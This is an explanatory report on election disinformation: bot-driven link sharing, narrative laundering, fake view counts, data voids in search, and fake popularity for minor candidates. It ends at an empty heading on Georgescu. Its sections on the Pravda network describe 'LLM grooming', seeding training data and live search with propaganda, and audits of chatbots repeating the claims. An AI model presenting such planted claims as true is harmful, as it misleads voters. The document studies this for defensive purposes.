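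In December 2023, journalists at the BBC and researchers at Clemson University in South Carolina exposed the site DCWeekly as part of a Russian-backed network. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, used the site's switch to AI tools as a natural experiment. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, they examined nearly 23,000 articles from before and after the switch and found that output had doubled while the articles remained as persuasive as before. The doubling matters more for information pollution, since even an unpersuasive article can take up a place in a search result.

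### How bots spread links in 2016 and 2017

Shao and colleagues studied how links to fake articles spread during and after the 2016 US presidential campaign. They judged whole websites rather than single articles because hundreds of thousands of articles were too many to fact-check. Their list of 120 sources, merged from several other lists, included satire and partisan sites as well as sites that published fabricated stories. To test the list, they checked a random sample of articles and could verify fewer than 15%. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with only the 65 sources that appeared on at least three of the original lists.

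Between mid-May 2016 and the end of March 2017, the researchers collected 389,569 articles from these sources and all 13,617,425 public tweets that linked to them. For comparison, they collected 15,053 articles from seven fact-checking organisations and the 1,133,674 tweets that linked to them. The low-credibility sources published about 26 articles for every fact-check. The average fact-check drew more tweets, about 75 against 35, but a few very popular articles have a large effect on such averages, and popularity was distributed similarly in both groups. Most articles of both kinds got little attention. The low-credibility sources drew twelve times as many tweets in total because they published so many more articles.

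Shao and colleagues found that the more tweets a low-credibility article had, the more those tweets came from a small group of accounts, although normally any one account should matter less as more people share a story. A single account might post the same article hundreds or even thousands of times.

The researchers checked whether these accounts were bots using Botometer, the classifier that Ferrara had applied to the same election. In a random sample of 915 accounts that had shared at least one low-credibility article, it labelled 6% as bots. Those bots had posted 31% of the tweets linking to such articles and had shared 34% of the articles. These shares seem to depend on only about 55 bots, so they are less precise than they look. Among 961 of the most active spreaders, Botometer labelled 33% as bots, more than five times the rate in the random sample, though the other two-thirds looked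 human.

Bots also shared links early. Shao and colleagues took the 1,000 most viral low-credibility stories and 60,000 of the accounts that shared them, and examined the first hour after each link appeared. Bots were most common in the first few seconds. The researchers conjecture that this early sharing shows an article to many users and makes it more likely to go viral. That is plausible, since feeds and trending lists respond to early activity, but the timing alone cannot prove it. A bot that automatically posts everything a site publishes will be first to share every article, whether or not it goes viral, and this analysis covered only viral ones.

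The third tactic was to mention well-known users in tweets that contained a link. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets, each linking to the same false claim that millions of illegal immigrants had voted. Among accounts that linked to the 1,000 most viral stories, those with the highest bot scores tended to mention users with more followers. The operators presumably hoped that a famous user would think the story was widely discussed and share it. Replies carried only a small share of the links, however, so this tactic only supplemented ordinary posting. The researchers also looked for signs that bots faked their locations to target swing states, but found none.

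People did most of the retweeting, and they retweeted links from bots as often as links from other people. Articles with more bot tweets also had disproportionately more human tweets, which was not true of fact-checks. Bots may have drawn people in, or their operators may have chosen stories that people already liked.

The researchers then estimated how much bots mattered by deleting accounts one at a time from a map of who had retweeted whom before the election, which included 630,368 accounts. Deleting the most influential accounts, which were unlikely to be bots, reduced the spread most. Deleting the accounts most likely to be bots was the second-best way to reduce the number of different articles in circulation, but it was effective at reducing total retweets only after they had deleted more than 10% of all accounts. The estimate probably overstates the effect of removing bots because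 it assumes that people who retweeted a deleted bot would not have found the article elsewhere.

### Why people can matter more than bots

In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) followed stories on Twitter that fact-checkers had judged true or false, and found that the false ones spread farther and faster. Bots sped up both kinds about equally, so the researchers concluded that false news spread more than true news because people were more likely to share it.

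Both findings can be true, because one concerns the volume of sharing by bots and the other concerns the advantage of false stories over true ones. Suppose that people would share a false story 100 times and a true one 60 times without any help, and that bots add 50 shares to the false story and 30 to the true one. Bots then account for a third of all sharing, close to the 31% that Shao and colleagues estimated. But the false story leads by 150 to 90, the same ratio as 100 to 60. Removing every bot would cut total sharing by a third and leave that ratio unchanged.

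The studies also looked at different material. Shao and colleagues point out that Vosoughi's team covered only the small subset of stories that fact-checkers had examined, while most of the articles in Shao's data had never been fact-checked. Fact-checkers tend to choose claims that many people have already seen, so stories that only bots kept in circulation would rarely be included in the 2018 study. That study also did not consider how bots can help an article spread by resharing links that a person posted first.

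Vosoughi, Roy and Aral found that bots helped true and false stories about equally, whereas the other study found a link between bot activity and human sharing only for low-credibility articles. That second comparison is weaker than it seems, because it uses fact-checks, a specialised kind of article, to represent accurate reporting in general. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral therefore give the better explanation of why false news spread faster than true news on Twitter. But the total number of links also matters to a voter whose feed is full of them, and bots added substantially to that total. Both studies describe Twitter as it was years before language models could write the posts.

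### Eleven invented stories about Zelenskyy

A more recent study traced 11 stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from their invention until real people were repeating them. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) present the study in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, an interview with Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University. Storm-1516 spread the stories, which accused Zelenskyy of corruption and extravagance. In one, he had bought a villa in Egypt, and in another, his wife had bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery.

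Linvill describes a process called narrative laundering. Operators invent a story and place it online, then use influencers, much as marketing companies do, to introduce it to communities that would like it to be true. Members of those communities repeat it without knowing where it came from. The influencers do much the same job that bots did in 2016, giving the story an audience before ordinary people pick it up.

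The invented details made the stories easy to measure. Almost nobody had used the word "Cartier" in posts about Zelenskyy before, and nobody could discuss the jewellery story without it. Warren and Linvill could therefore count how many posts on X mentioned Zelenskyy and how many of those also contained the distinctive word, without collecting the text of millions of posts, which X now makes expensive. For a story about a yacht, the share was practically zero in the weeks before the story appeared. On average across the 11 stories, posts about a story made up about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy in the week after its introduction.

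This measures attention rather than belief, since someone who mocks the yacht story uses the word "yacht" just as a believer does. Attention is the right measure for crowding out, because posts that mock a fake story take up as much space as posts that repeat it. The average may be higher than it would be for typical fake stories, since the researchers chose well-documented ones, and a story that fails completely leaves little to document. The figure also counts posts, not views. Even so, one in twelve posts about a wartime president is a large share for a story made up a few days earlier.

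Linvill thinks the operators often aim to change what people talk about more than what they think. A politician who sees the topic everywhere may mistake it for public opinion, so the operation can also influence politicians who don't share the belief.

### Fake view counts before the 2026 midterms

In the autumn of 2026, another Russian operation put the logos of real news outlets on invented videos instead of using a website. Researchers call the network Matryoshka, Operation Overload or Storm-1679. The Insider's *Pro-Kremlin Matryoshka bot network spreads fakes about purported European conflict* describes an earlier campaign that used the branding of the French newspaper Le Figaro and fake covers of Western publications.

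The campaign against Democratic candidates began in September. Antibot4Navalny, which tracks pro-Russian bots, gave details of 16 videos for The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026). At least eight posts, each with two videos, appeared on X on 11 and 12 September. The videos showed Julia Roberts, Christopher Lloyd and other celebrities under CNN's logo, apparently telling viewers not to vote for Democrats. Some attacked particular candidates, including one that falsely accused Roy Cooper, a Senate candidate in North Carolina, of calling for 12 to 15 million more immigrants to keep groceries cheap. Bloomberg reported in October that scores of other clips had falsely accused Democratic candidates of corruption and improprieties, according to Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026).

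Bloomberg's main finding, as Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) summarises it, was that a clip could collect up to 200,000 views in its first hour, after which the count stopped moving. The posts drew almost no likes or reposts. When people are really watching a video, its view count rises unevenly and then slows, and some viewers like or repost it. A count that jumps and then freezes suggests that the operator ordered and received a fixed number of views.

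Other operators have been clumsier. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found Matryoshka videos on TikTok with ten times more likes than views, according to Odessa Journal, and most of the network's posts that survived moderation showed no sign that real people were spreading them. Fake engagement is easy to buy. NATO StratCom COE, a strategic communications research centre, repeatedly buys it to test how well platforms respond. In one round, more than 30,000 inauthentic accounts delivered over 100,000 items of engagement across seven platforms. The platforms removed on average just over half of the accounts the researchers identified, their highest rate so far.

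Real Americans probably saw far less of Matryoshka's material than its view counts suggested. The reach of Storm-1516, which was active in the same weeks, is harder to judge from view counts. On 20 October, videos appeared on X that baselessly accused James Talarico, a Texas Democrat, of sexual assault, and one post passed 1.3 million views. Researchers at Clemson and two analysis firms, Graphika and Alethea, attributed the videos to Storm-1516. It is uncertain how many people those views represent, but real people did discuss the same network's stories about Zelenskyy.

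Operators may pay for views on a video that few people watch because a high view count can make the next visitor take it more seriously, and may lead a journalist to report on it or a ranking system to recommend it. They may also want good figures to show to whoever pays them.

### What a reader loses without believing the story

Voters who correctly reject every fake article still lose the time they spend checking, as they do with junk posts. Some operations also take up professionals' time. Recorded Future (2024), a security company, found that the Matryoshka operation emailed fake material to media organisations, fact-checkers and researchers as well as posting it publicly.

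Fake popularity also makes view counts a less reliable guide to what is worth reading. People who cannot read everything look at what others are reading, and this usually works. Suppose that one story in ten is of real public interest, that 80% of those get a high view count, and that only 5% of the rest do. A story with a high count then has a 64% chance of being of real public interest. If operators inflate counts until 20% of the other stories also have a high one, the chance drops to 31%. A high count becomes less useful for every story, including honest ones, so readers are worse off even if no particular video fools them. In *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, from Georgetown's McCourt School, the researcher Renée DiResta says that fake likes and shares also make a position look more widely held than it is. Bloomberg's findings suggest that readers could check for fake popularity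 by comparing views with likes, but this would stop working if operators bought both in believable proportions.

Finally, voters lose the ability to recognise an outlet by its appearance. Gordon (2026), in *How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections*, imagines someone who watches genuine videos from the New York Times and ABC News, then sees more videos in their feed with the same logos but invented stories. Links may be even harder to judge than logos. In the data that Shao and colleagues collected in 2016 and 2017, 44% of the links redirected readers to another address, mostly through link-shortening services, so readers could not see the destination before clicking.

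Looking closely at a site or article is a less reliable way to spot fakes than it used to be. In 2023, Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health recommended that readers check a site's "About Us" page for its owners and mission, and whether its articles quote sources. A language model can now write a convincing mission statement and invent the quotations, and the Kalamazoo Beacon described itself in terms that would suit any real local paper. Some of Matryoshka's videos carried QR codes that supposedly let viewers verify them.

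Large outlets can cope with this fairly well, because a reader who doubts a CNN video can look for it on CNN's own site. A small newspaper doesn't have a well-known name to rely on. If it started last year, has two reporters and covers one county, it looks almost exactly like the Beacon to a stranger.

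## What voters find when they search or ask a chatbot

Readers who doubt an unfamiliar newspaper, or a story about a candidate, often look it up. Searching should protect them better than scrolling does, but a search engine can only return published pages, including those from polluters.

### Fresh tweets on Google's first page in 2010

Spammers manipulated search engines well before they turned to social media, for instance by building groups of sites that linked to one another. Google made this easier in December 2009, when it followed Microsoft's Bing in adding real-time results, mostly the newest tweets, near the top of the page. A tweet could appear there without links or a reputation, as long as it was recent and matched the search.

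In the final week before the January 2010 special election for the US Senate in Massachusetts, Metaxas and Mustafaraj collected every tweet that named either main candidate. *The Fake News Spreading Plague* (Mustafaraj and Metaxas, 2017) describes what they found. On 15 January, someone registered a website that used out-of-context clips from a speech by the Democrat, Martha Coakley, to support the false claim that she opposed employing Catholics in emergency rooms. The same day, nine Twitter accounts with names such as "CoakleyAgainstU" appeared within 15 minutes of one another. In 138 minutes they sent 929 tweets linking to the site, addressed to 573 people.

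The operators sent every tweet as a reply to someone already interested in the race, and 96% of the recipients had tweeted about it in the previous few hours. A quarter of the recipients, 143 people, retweeted the message, and the researchers estimated that these retweets could have reached 61,732 users. Twitter suspended all nine accounts, but at the time deleting a tweet did not delete its retweets. Similarly, Google's filter left out tweets from accounts that looked like spammers but showed retweets of the same messages by ordinary users.

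The published screenshot of Google results with tweets attacking Coakley dates from 12 January, three days before the nine accounts existed, so it does not show that they put the smear on Google's first page. It illustrates a simpler method, in which a candidate's supporters, human or automated, repeated the same messages so that one was always recent. The repetition would have annoyed their followers, but the messages were meant for everyone who searched for Coakley's name.

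Mustafaraj and Metaxas write that Google withdrew Realtime Search, which showed tweets in its results, during 2010 because it did not want to give anonymous accounts such a prominent place. News reports point to a business dispute instead. CNNMoney's *Google shuts down Realtime Search as Twitter deal expires* (2011) reported that the tweets disappeared on 2 July 2011, when Google's agreement with Twitter ran out, and that neither company explained why. *Tweets are back in Google search* (Ingram, 2015) reported that the two companies had apparently disagreed about payment. Tweets returned to Google's mobile results in May 2015 under a new deal. By 2017, the tweets shown in a search for a person came from that person's own account, so strangers could no longer attack a candidate this way.

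### Data voids

Google could remove the tweets because it had better pages to show in their place, but for some searches it has none. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) call a search term a "data void" when relevant material is limited, missing or deeply problematic. Whoever publishes on such a term fills its search results.

Suppose polluters invent a story that the county board candidate took money from a quarry owner, and always call it "the gravel pit payoff". The local newspaper has covered the county's gravel contracts for years but has never used that phrase, because the payoff never happened. A voter who searches for the county's name and "gravel contract" finds the newspaper, but if she searches for "gravel pit payoff", she finds six sites that all tell the invented story. Even a ranking system that put every reliable page above every unreliable one would return the same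 six sites, since no reliable page contains the phrase.

Six sites also look like six sources, although five of them may have copied the first.

The candidate's name is a partial void because there are few reliable pages about her. If the only ones are two newspaper reports and her own site, seven polluted articles are enough to fill the rest of a ten-result first page. A presidential candidate has thousands of reliable pages, which polluted articles would have to outrank to reach the first page.

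A void can also open and close within days. According to the summary of *Data voids*, most are harmless until something, such as breaking news or an unfamiliar phrase in a reporter's story, leads many people to search for the same term at once. If the payoff story appears on the Friday before a Tuesday election and the newspaper's rebuttal appears the following Wednesday, the void lasts five days, including election day.

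### Experiments on looking up false news

Many guides to spotting misinformation tell people to search online for a story they doubt. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested this advice in five US experiments between late 2019 and late 2021. Every day they took the most popular recent article from each of five groups of news sites, mainstream and low-quality, and sent it to participants, usually within two or three days of publication. Six professional fact-checkers rated the articles, and the researchers treated the most common rating as correct.

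| Experiment | Comparison | People recruited | Rise in the share who rated a false article as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one group encouraged to search, another not | 3,006 | 5.7 points |
| 2 | the same people before and after searching | 4,252 | 7.1 points |
| 3 | as in 2, with the same articles months later | 4,042 | 6.6 points |
| 4 | as in 2, with COVID-19 articles only | 1,130 | 6.7 points |
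| 5 | one group required to search, another not | 1,677 | 10.7 points |

In the first four experiments, roughly a third of people believed a false article before they searched, and searching raised that share by about a fifth. Only some recruits saw a false article (1,010 in the second experiment), so the samples behind the last column are smaller than the recruitment figures. In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly rated an article as false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it as true changed to false. In the third experiment, searching still raised belief even though fact-checkers and newspapers had had months to respond to the articles.

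In the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that saved their top ten Google results, and the researchers used NewsGuard ratings to judge how reliable news sites were. When people searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% when they searched about a true article. Belief in false articles rose among people for whom at least a tenth of the links were unreliable, but not among those who saw only highly rated news sites.

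This pattern fits the idea that bad results mislead people, but does not prove it. The researchers randomly assigned people to search or not, but did not randomly assign the results they saw. People who are easily misled may also search in ways that bring up worse pages.

Search results depended heavily on what people typed. About 9% of queries were the article's headline or web address, and 77% of those returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. Part of the gap arises because such a query often finds the false article itself, but when the researchers excluded that article, the figures were still 57% and 18%. One headline warned that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Searches with "famine" but without "engineered" in front of it returned no unreliable results, while 63% of those with "engineered famine" returned at least one. Hardly anyone except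 the story's promoters uses the full phrase. People with less digital literacy were more likely to paste in the headline.

Searching also raised belief in true articles, so it seems to make people more willing to believe things in general. In the first experiment, belief rose by 7.2 points for true articles and 5.7 for false ones. At those rates, searching makes a voter more accurate only if at least 44% of the stories she looks up are true. In the second experiment, belief in true articles rose by only 2.1 points, and at least 77% of the stories would have to be true. Most news that people read is true, but they probably look up stories they find suspicious, a smaller share of which are true. Searching most clearly raised belief in true stories from low-quality sites. For mainstream outlets, the effect was small or absent in most experiments, partly because 65% to 80% of people already believed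 their true articles.

The experiments are limited because participants judged articles that the researchers had chosen, fact-checkers often disagreed about which articles were false, and Google has changed since 2021. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, a smaller study, found the opposite effect. Its 104 participants watched misleading videos, then searched online, and rated the videos less credible after searching than before. Three of the experiments by Aslett and colleagues also compared ratings before and after searching, so the results may differ because of the material. The five experiments together are stronger evidence because they used many articles, and two of them included a separate group that did not search.

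### What this means for the advice to look it up

Telling voters to look a story up is incomplete advice, and for some stories it is bad advice. Someone who pastes the headline into a search engine is searching for pages that use the polluters' own words. Describing the event in plain words or searching for the outlet's name gives reliable pages a better chance of matching. Several unfamiliar sites with the same story should count as one source until there is some sign that they worked independently.

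Silence from reliable outlets is also evidence that a story is false, but its strength depends on the race. Suppose major outlets would report a presidential candidate's arrest 99 times out of 100. Their silence is then 100 times more likely if the story is false than if it is true. A county paper with two reporters might report only three in ten arrests of board candidates. Its silence is only about 1.4 times more likely if the story is false, so the voter learns almost nothing from it. Voters in small races therefore face more gaps in reliable coverage and learn less from them.

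### The Pravda network

Unfamiliar sites are easier to notice in a list of search results than behind a chatbot's answer or an AI summary, and many users never look further. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that 60% of searches end without a click.

The best-known attempt to pollute these answers is the Pravda network. It began in April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and has grown to about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). About 40 are in Russian and have web addresses that refer to regions of Ukraine. The network only republishes content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, in dozens of languages.

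The American Sunlight Project, a research group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about 10,000 a day and 66 a day per site. The figure also appears in NewsGuard's report, a copy of which is in the AI Incident Database. The group thought its estimate was probably too low. Few people would read such a site, and in February 2025 the group warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots instead.

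Its articles could reach a chatbot in two ways. A claim that appears on enough web pages may become part of what a model learns in training, and critics call deliberate attempts at this "LLM grooming". A chatbot could also find the articles when it runs a live search to answer a question, and a single article is enough if nothing better exists. NewsGuard reports that John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

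*TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on building a language model, describes removing the Pravda network's sites from the training data, along with other sites under EU sanctions. But removing those sites does not remove copies of their claims elsewhere. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes how links to the network have spread through Wikipedia's source lists and Community Notes, the corrections users write on X.

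Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found hundreds of web pages that cite the network, including pages on the sites of the Washington Post and an Iowa newspaper. The list also includes NewsGuard's site, so some of these pages presumably cite the network to criticise it. A search engine that counts links as a sign of standing may not distinguish critical links from endorsements.

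### Why two audits got 33% and 5%

In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. According to The Daily Declaration (2025), an Australian news site, NewsGuard tested them on 15 false stories with prompts such as "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?"

A few weeks later, on 22 April, researchers at the universities of Manchester and Bern ran their own test, reported in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025). They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each of two cities, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those used the link to support the false claim.

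Both the prompts and the scoring help explain the gap. NewsGuard asked why Zelensky banned Truth Social, so a chatbot had to reject the false premise that he had banned it to answer correctly. "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" would be easier. Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts or its scoring rules, chose obscure claims that were likely to slip past safety filters, and counted answers that mentioned a false claim while flagging it as disinformation.

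The researchers' own prompts were of three kinds. Five came from NewsGuard, three concerned well-known false claims that major outlets had already debunked, and five closely matched very specific Pravda stories, such as ones about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The researchers reasoned that if the network had groomed the models, its sites should turn up in answers to all three kinds. Of the 34 citations, 14 came from NewsGuard's prompts, 20 came from the very specific ones, and none came from the prompts about widely debunked claims. The researchers concluded that the chatbots cited Pravda because there were few other sources to cite.

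The average is low, but some chatbots did much worse than others, so a voter's risk depends on which one they use. Copilot produced almost all of the 34 citations of Pravda sites. It gave 80 answers to the ten narrower prompts, so about two in five of those answers must have cited one. Gemini supported false claims most often, giving 14 of the 21 answers that did so.

The evidence for data voids seems strong as an explanation of live search results, but it is weaker against grooming, because a model that had absorbed a false claim in training could repeat it without citing anything. The researchers also could not rule out that the chatbots had made some answers up. Voids can also be created deliberately, since whoever invents a claim creates a term that nobody else has written about. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure subjects,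 whereas Pravda translates nearly everything that pro-Kremlin sources produce. But a publisher of 3.6 million articles a year will fill many voids without trying to. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), which takes NewsGuard's side, also describes propaganda as exploiting gaps in online information, so the two sides disagree less about the mechanism than about how often it misleads people.

### Newer tests and election questions

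The problem persists in newer chatbots than those in both audits. In July 2026, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported that, according to researchers, chatbots were citing Russian propaganda from outlets under EU sanctions. In October, GDI published a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. All of its questions were built from known data voids, which are subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Claude repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral in 71%.

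Those headline figures count an answer that repeats a claim in order to dispute it. GDI also reported how the models presented the claims, which makes it possible to work out each outcome as an approximate share of all 128 answers:

| What the answer did | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| did not repeat the claim | 30% | 29% |
| repeated it, but flagged or contradicted it | 42% | 14% |
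| repeated it without judging it | 8% | 23% |
| presented it as true | 20% | 34% |

The models repeated false claims about equally often, but Mistral presented them as true much more often. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation. A careful journalist might write the same thing, but this answer still counts towards the 70%. Mistral answered the question eight times, and its answers ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact. Two voters who ask the same question can therefore get opposite answers.

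Even the strictest count gives 20% and 34%, far above the 5% in the 2025 study. The models were different, and GDI deliberately asked only about voids, so the two results are compatible. For example, if one question in 50 falls into a void and 70% of the answers there repeat a false claim, those answers make up 1.4% of the total. It is not known how often voters' real questions fall into voids, but it will be more often for questions about a county board candidate than about a president.

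GDI also told Claude to ignore 191 listed sites. In 34 matched answers, the number that drew on those sites fell from 30 to one. The number that agreed with the false claim barely differed (10 and 13), possibly because other sites had already copied the claims, but the sample is too small to be conclusive.

The questions in the 2025 study and in GDI's test mostly concern Russia and the war in Ukraine. There is less evidence about elections. NPR found that ChatGPT had cited some of the fake local newspapers that promoted Democratic House candidates in 2026. A voter who asked the chatbot about a House candidate could therefore receive campaign material cited to what looked like a local newspaper.

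Chatbots sometimes decline to answer election questions, and *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) is about auditing that kind of moderation across languages and interfaces. Refusals make error rates harder to interpret, because a chatbot that refuses every question about a candidate never repeats a false claim, but the voter still has to look elsewhere.

A third way of scoring judges the sources rather than the answer. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) tests chat assistants on claims about topics including mail-in voting in the 2020 US election and a New York law on voting by non-citizens. Its credibility rate is the number of cited sites with good ratings for factual reporting, divided by the number of cited sites with any rating. This works reasonably well for national politics, where raters know most of the outlets. But a newly registered fake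 local paper has no rating, so the calculation leaves it out. An answer that cites two well-rated national newspapers and four fake local ones would have a credibility rate of 100%.

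## How fake popularity makes a minor candidate prominent

Searching helps only voters who already have a name to look up. Most people learn the names of minor candidates by chance, from a feed, a trending list or a news report, and all three favour candidates who already seem to be attracting interest. Fake followers, likes and comments can create that impression. In the 2010 Massachusetts race, repeated tweets shaped what people found when they searched for a candidate, but fake popularity has an earlier effect, on which candidates they hear of at all.

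### Why an unknown gains more than a front-runner

Suppose that people mention a front-runner 100,000 times a day on social media and a minor candidate 1,000 times, and that each campaign buys 10,000 fake mentions a day. The front-runner's total rises by a tenth, to 110,000, while the minor candidate's rises elevenfold, to 11,000. Adding f fake mentions to m genuine ones multiplies the total by 1 + f/m, so the same purchase produces a larger proportional increase for a candidate with fewer genuine mentions. The front-runner would have to buy a million fake mentions a day to get an elevenfold increase.

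Trending lists rank by growth, so an elevenfold rise stands out while a 10% rise looks like a busy day. This helps the minor candidate, who would still be far behind on a list ordered by totals. A platform could reduce this advantage by ignoring growth from a very small base, but it would then also miss some genuine newcomers.

The front-runner also has less to gain from publicity. If 95% of voters already know her name, publicity can introduce her to only the other 5%, while a candidate known to 10% of voters can still be introduced to the remaining 90%.

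Fake popularity is also easier to detect for a minor candidate, because fake mentions make up 91% of her new total but only 9% of the front-runner's. An elevenfold jump with no news behind it should look odd to anyone who checks. But few people check on minor candidates, and exposing the fakery after election day is too late to help voters.

Minor campaigns can easily afford fake popularity. *Step by Step Through Călin Georgescu's TikTok Campaign Playbook* (Šlerka, 2025) describes how journalists at the Czech outlet Investigace.cz bought 1,000 TikTok likes for a cat video. The likes cost less than three euros and arrived within ten minutes. For about 1,700 euros, a candidate could have made 20,000 followers look like 120,000.

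### From fake likes to a familiar name

Fake popularity wins votes only if the fake engagement raises a post's rank, the higher rank brings real viewers, some of those viewers remember the candidate's name, and some of them decide that the candidate has a chance. Press coverage may then reach people who never saw the posts. Suppose a campaign reaches a million real voters, 30% of them remember the name, 10% of those consider voting for the candidate, and 20% of those do. The candidate gains 6,000 votes, which is enough to decide most county board races but less than 0.1% of the total in a national election with nine million voters.

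There is fairly direct evidence that fake engagement changes what TikTok shows people. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* describes a test that the Romanian outlet Recorder published in December 2024. An entrepreneur, Levi Elekes, invented a politician and used software to give a video of him a million views in an hour, along with fake likes and comments. TikTok then began to recommend the invented politician in its search bar. *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025), by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, adds that the account soon appeared in real users' feeds. This was a single test, and it didn't establish how many real people watched.

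Fake reactions can also attract real ones. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran an experiment on a website where people vote on comments about news articles. They gave some comments one fake upvote as soon as they appeared. The next reader was 32% more likely to vote such a comment up, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. The effect appeared in comments about politics, but not in those on some other subjects.

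*Name Recognition and Candidate Support* (Kam and Zechmeister, 2013) reports that familiarity with a candidate's name can increase support for him. In laboratory experiments, participants supported a candidate more after his name was flashed on a screen too briefly for them to notice. The main reason seemed to be that they assumed a candidate with a familiar name had a better chance of winning. The effect faded when participants knew which candidate was the incumbent, so familiarity probably matters most when voters know little else about the candidates. Kam and Zechmeister also put up yard signs for an invented candidate near a school before a local election. Parents who drove past the signs were more likely to name him among their choices.

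A bandwagon effect occurs when people support something because others seem to support it. In *The Bandwagon Effect in an Online Voting Experiment With Real Political Organizations*, Farjam (2021) found that options leading in a poll gained votes when people saw the poll first. A minor candidate polling at 5% should therefore lose votes when people see the polls. Fake popularity gives voters a second measure of support that contradicts the polls. It may matter most to people who want to vote against the main parties and are trying to guess which outsider other protest voters will choose.

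The evidence on press coverage is less direct. *Disinformation Spillover* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2024) summarises two studies. One found that during the 2004 US presidential campaign, the visibility of conspiracy theories in Google's results influenced how much traditional media covered them, and that this coverage was associated with what people searched for. The other found that fake news sites had more influence than fact-checkers on the subjects legitimate outlets covered, mainly through partisan outlets. Both studies are about stories, and journalists may be more careful about presenting an unknown person as a serious candidate.

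### What fake votes did to news reading in South Korea

Lee and colleagues also measured whether fake engagement changes what real people go on to read. They studied a South Korean scandal known by its organiser's screen name, Druking. He was a popular blogger who secretly ran a company that manipulated online discussion. In January 2018 his team attacked the comments under one article on a leading news portal. The portal ranked comments by upvotes minus downvotes, so anyone with enough accounts could choose which comments readers saw first.

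The article drew 39,827 comments in its first 24 hours. Druking's team used some 2,300 accounts about 1.2 million times to vote these comments up or down, but wrote none of them. It voted up comments that attacked the government and voted down others, including some that mentioned opinion manipulation. Six of the comments it promoted finished in the top ten, but so did four it had voted down, because enough real users liked them.

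Law enforcement records identified the team's accounts, so the researchers knew which votes were fake. They compared 17,335 people who opened the article with 3,868 who opened one of 34 very similar articles that the team had left alone. They also scored how visible the manipulation was when each reader arrived. A comment the team promoted added 1 to the score if it ranked first, a half if it ranked second and a tenth if it ranked tenth, while comments the team opposed subtracted the same amounts. The score settled at about 3.5 once the rankings had stabilised. Genuine votes also affected the rankings, so the researchers based their estimates only on the part of the score that the team's votes predicted.

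Each extra point on the score was associated with about 0.33 more news pages an hour. The effect was strongest in the first three hours, at 1.34 pages, then fell to about 0.2. Political news gained more than sport, entertainment or other news, and readers searched more for words in the comments the team favoured. People under 30 responded more than people over 60.

These estimates look too large to take literally. The average user opened about 20 news pages a day, or less than one an hour, so a score of 3.5 would have more than doubled their reading. People may have opened the article at times when they were already reading a lot of news, and the comparison with similar articles may not have fully corrected for this.

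Fake engagement seems to have drawn people to politics much more than it steered them towards one side. Each point on the score widened the gap between anti-government and pro-government articles by only 0.007 pages an hour. At a score of 3.5, a reader would open one extra anti-government article about every 40 hours. Lee and colleagues did not measure votes, and the president and government in the story were already well known, so the result is little evidence of how far fake engagement can make an unknown candidate familiar.

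### Who loses

Fake popularity hurts other minor candidates first, because a trending list has few places and voters have limited time for outsiders. Suppose three outsiders each get 1,000 genuine mentions a day, so that each has a third of the attention outsiders receive. If one of them buys 10,000 fake mentions, her share rises to 85% and each of the others falls to 8%, although neither has lost any supporters. If a second candidate also buys 10,000, the remaining honest one is left with 4%. If all three buy them, each returns to a third and only the company selling the mentions gains. People may also dismiss an honest candidate's real supporters as bots.

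Fake popularity also harms voters who treat attention as a sign of support. Someone who prefers an honest outsider may switch to a candidate who seems to have momentum only because somebody bought inflated popularity figures.

Established parties get free publicity every day, which is unfair to minor candidates, some of whom deserve far more attention than they get. Fake popularity is a poor way to correct this, because it goes to whoever pays for it and voters cannot tell whether a candidate has risen because people like her ideas.

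### How Călin Georgescu became visible

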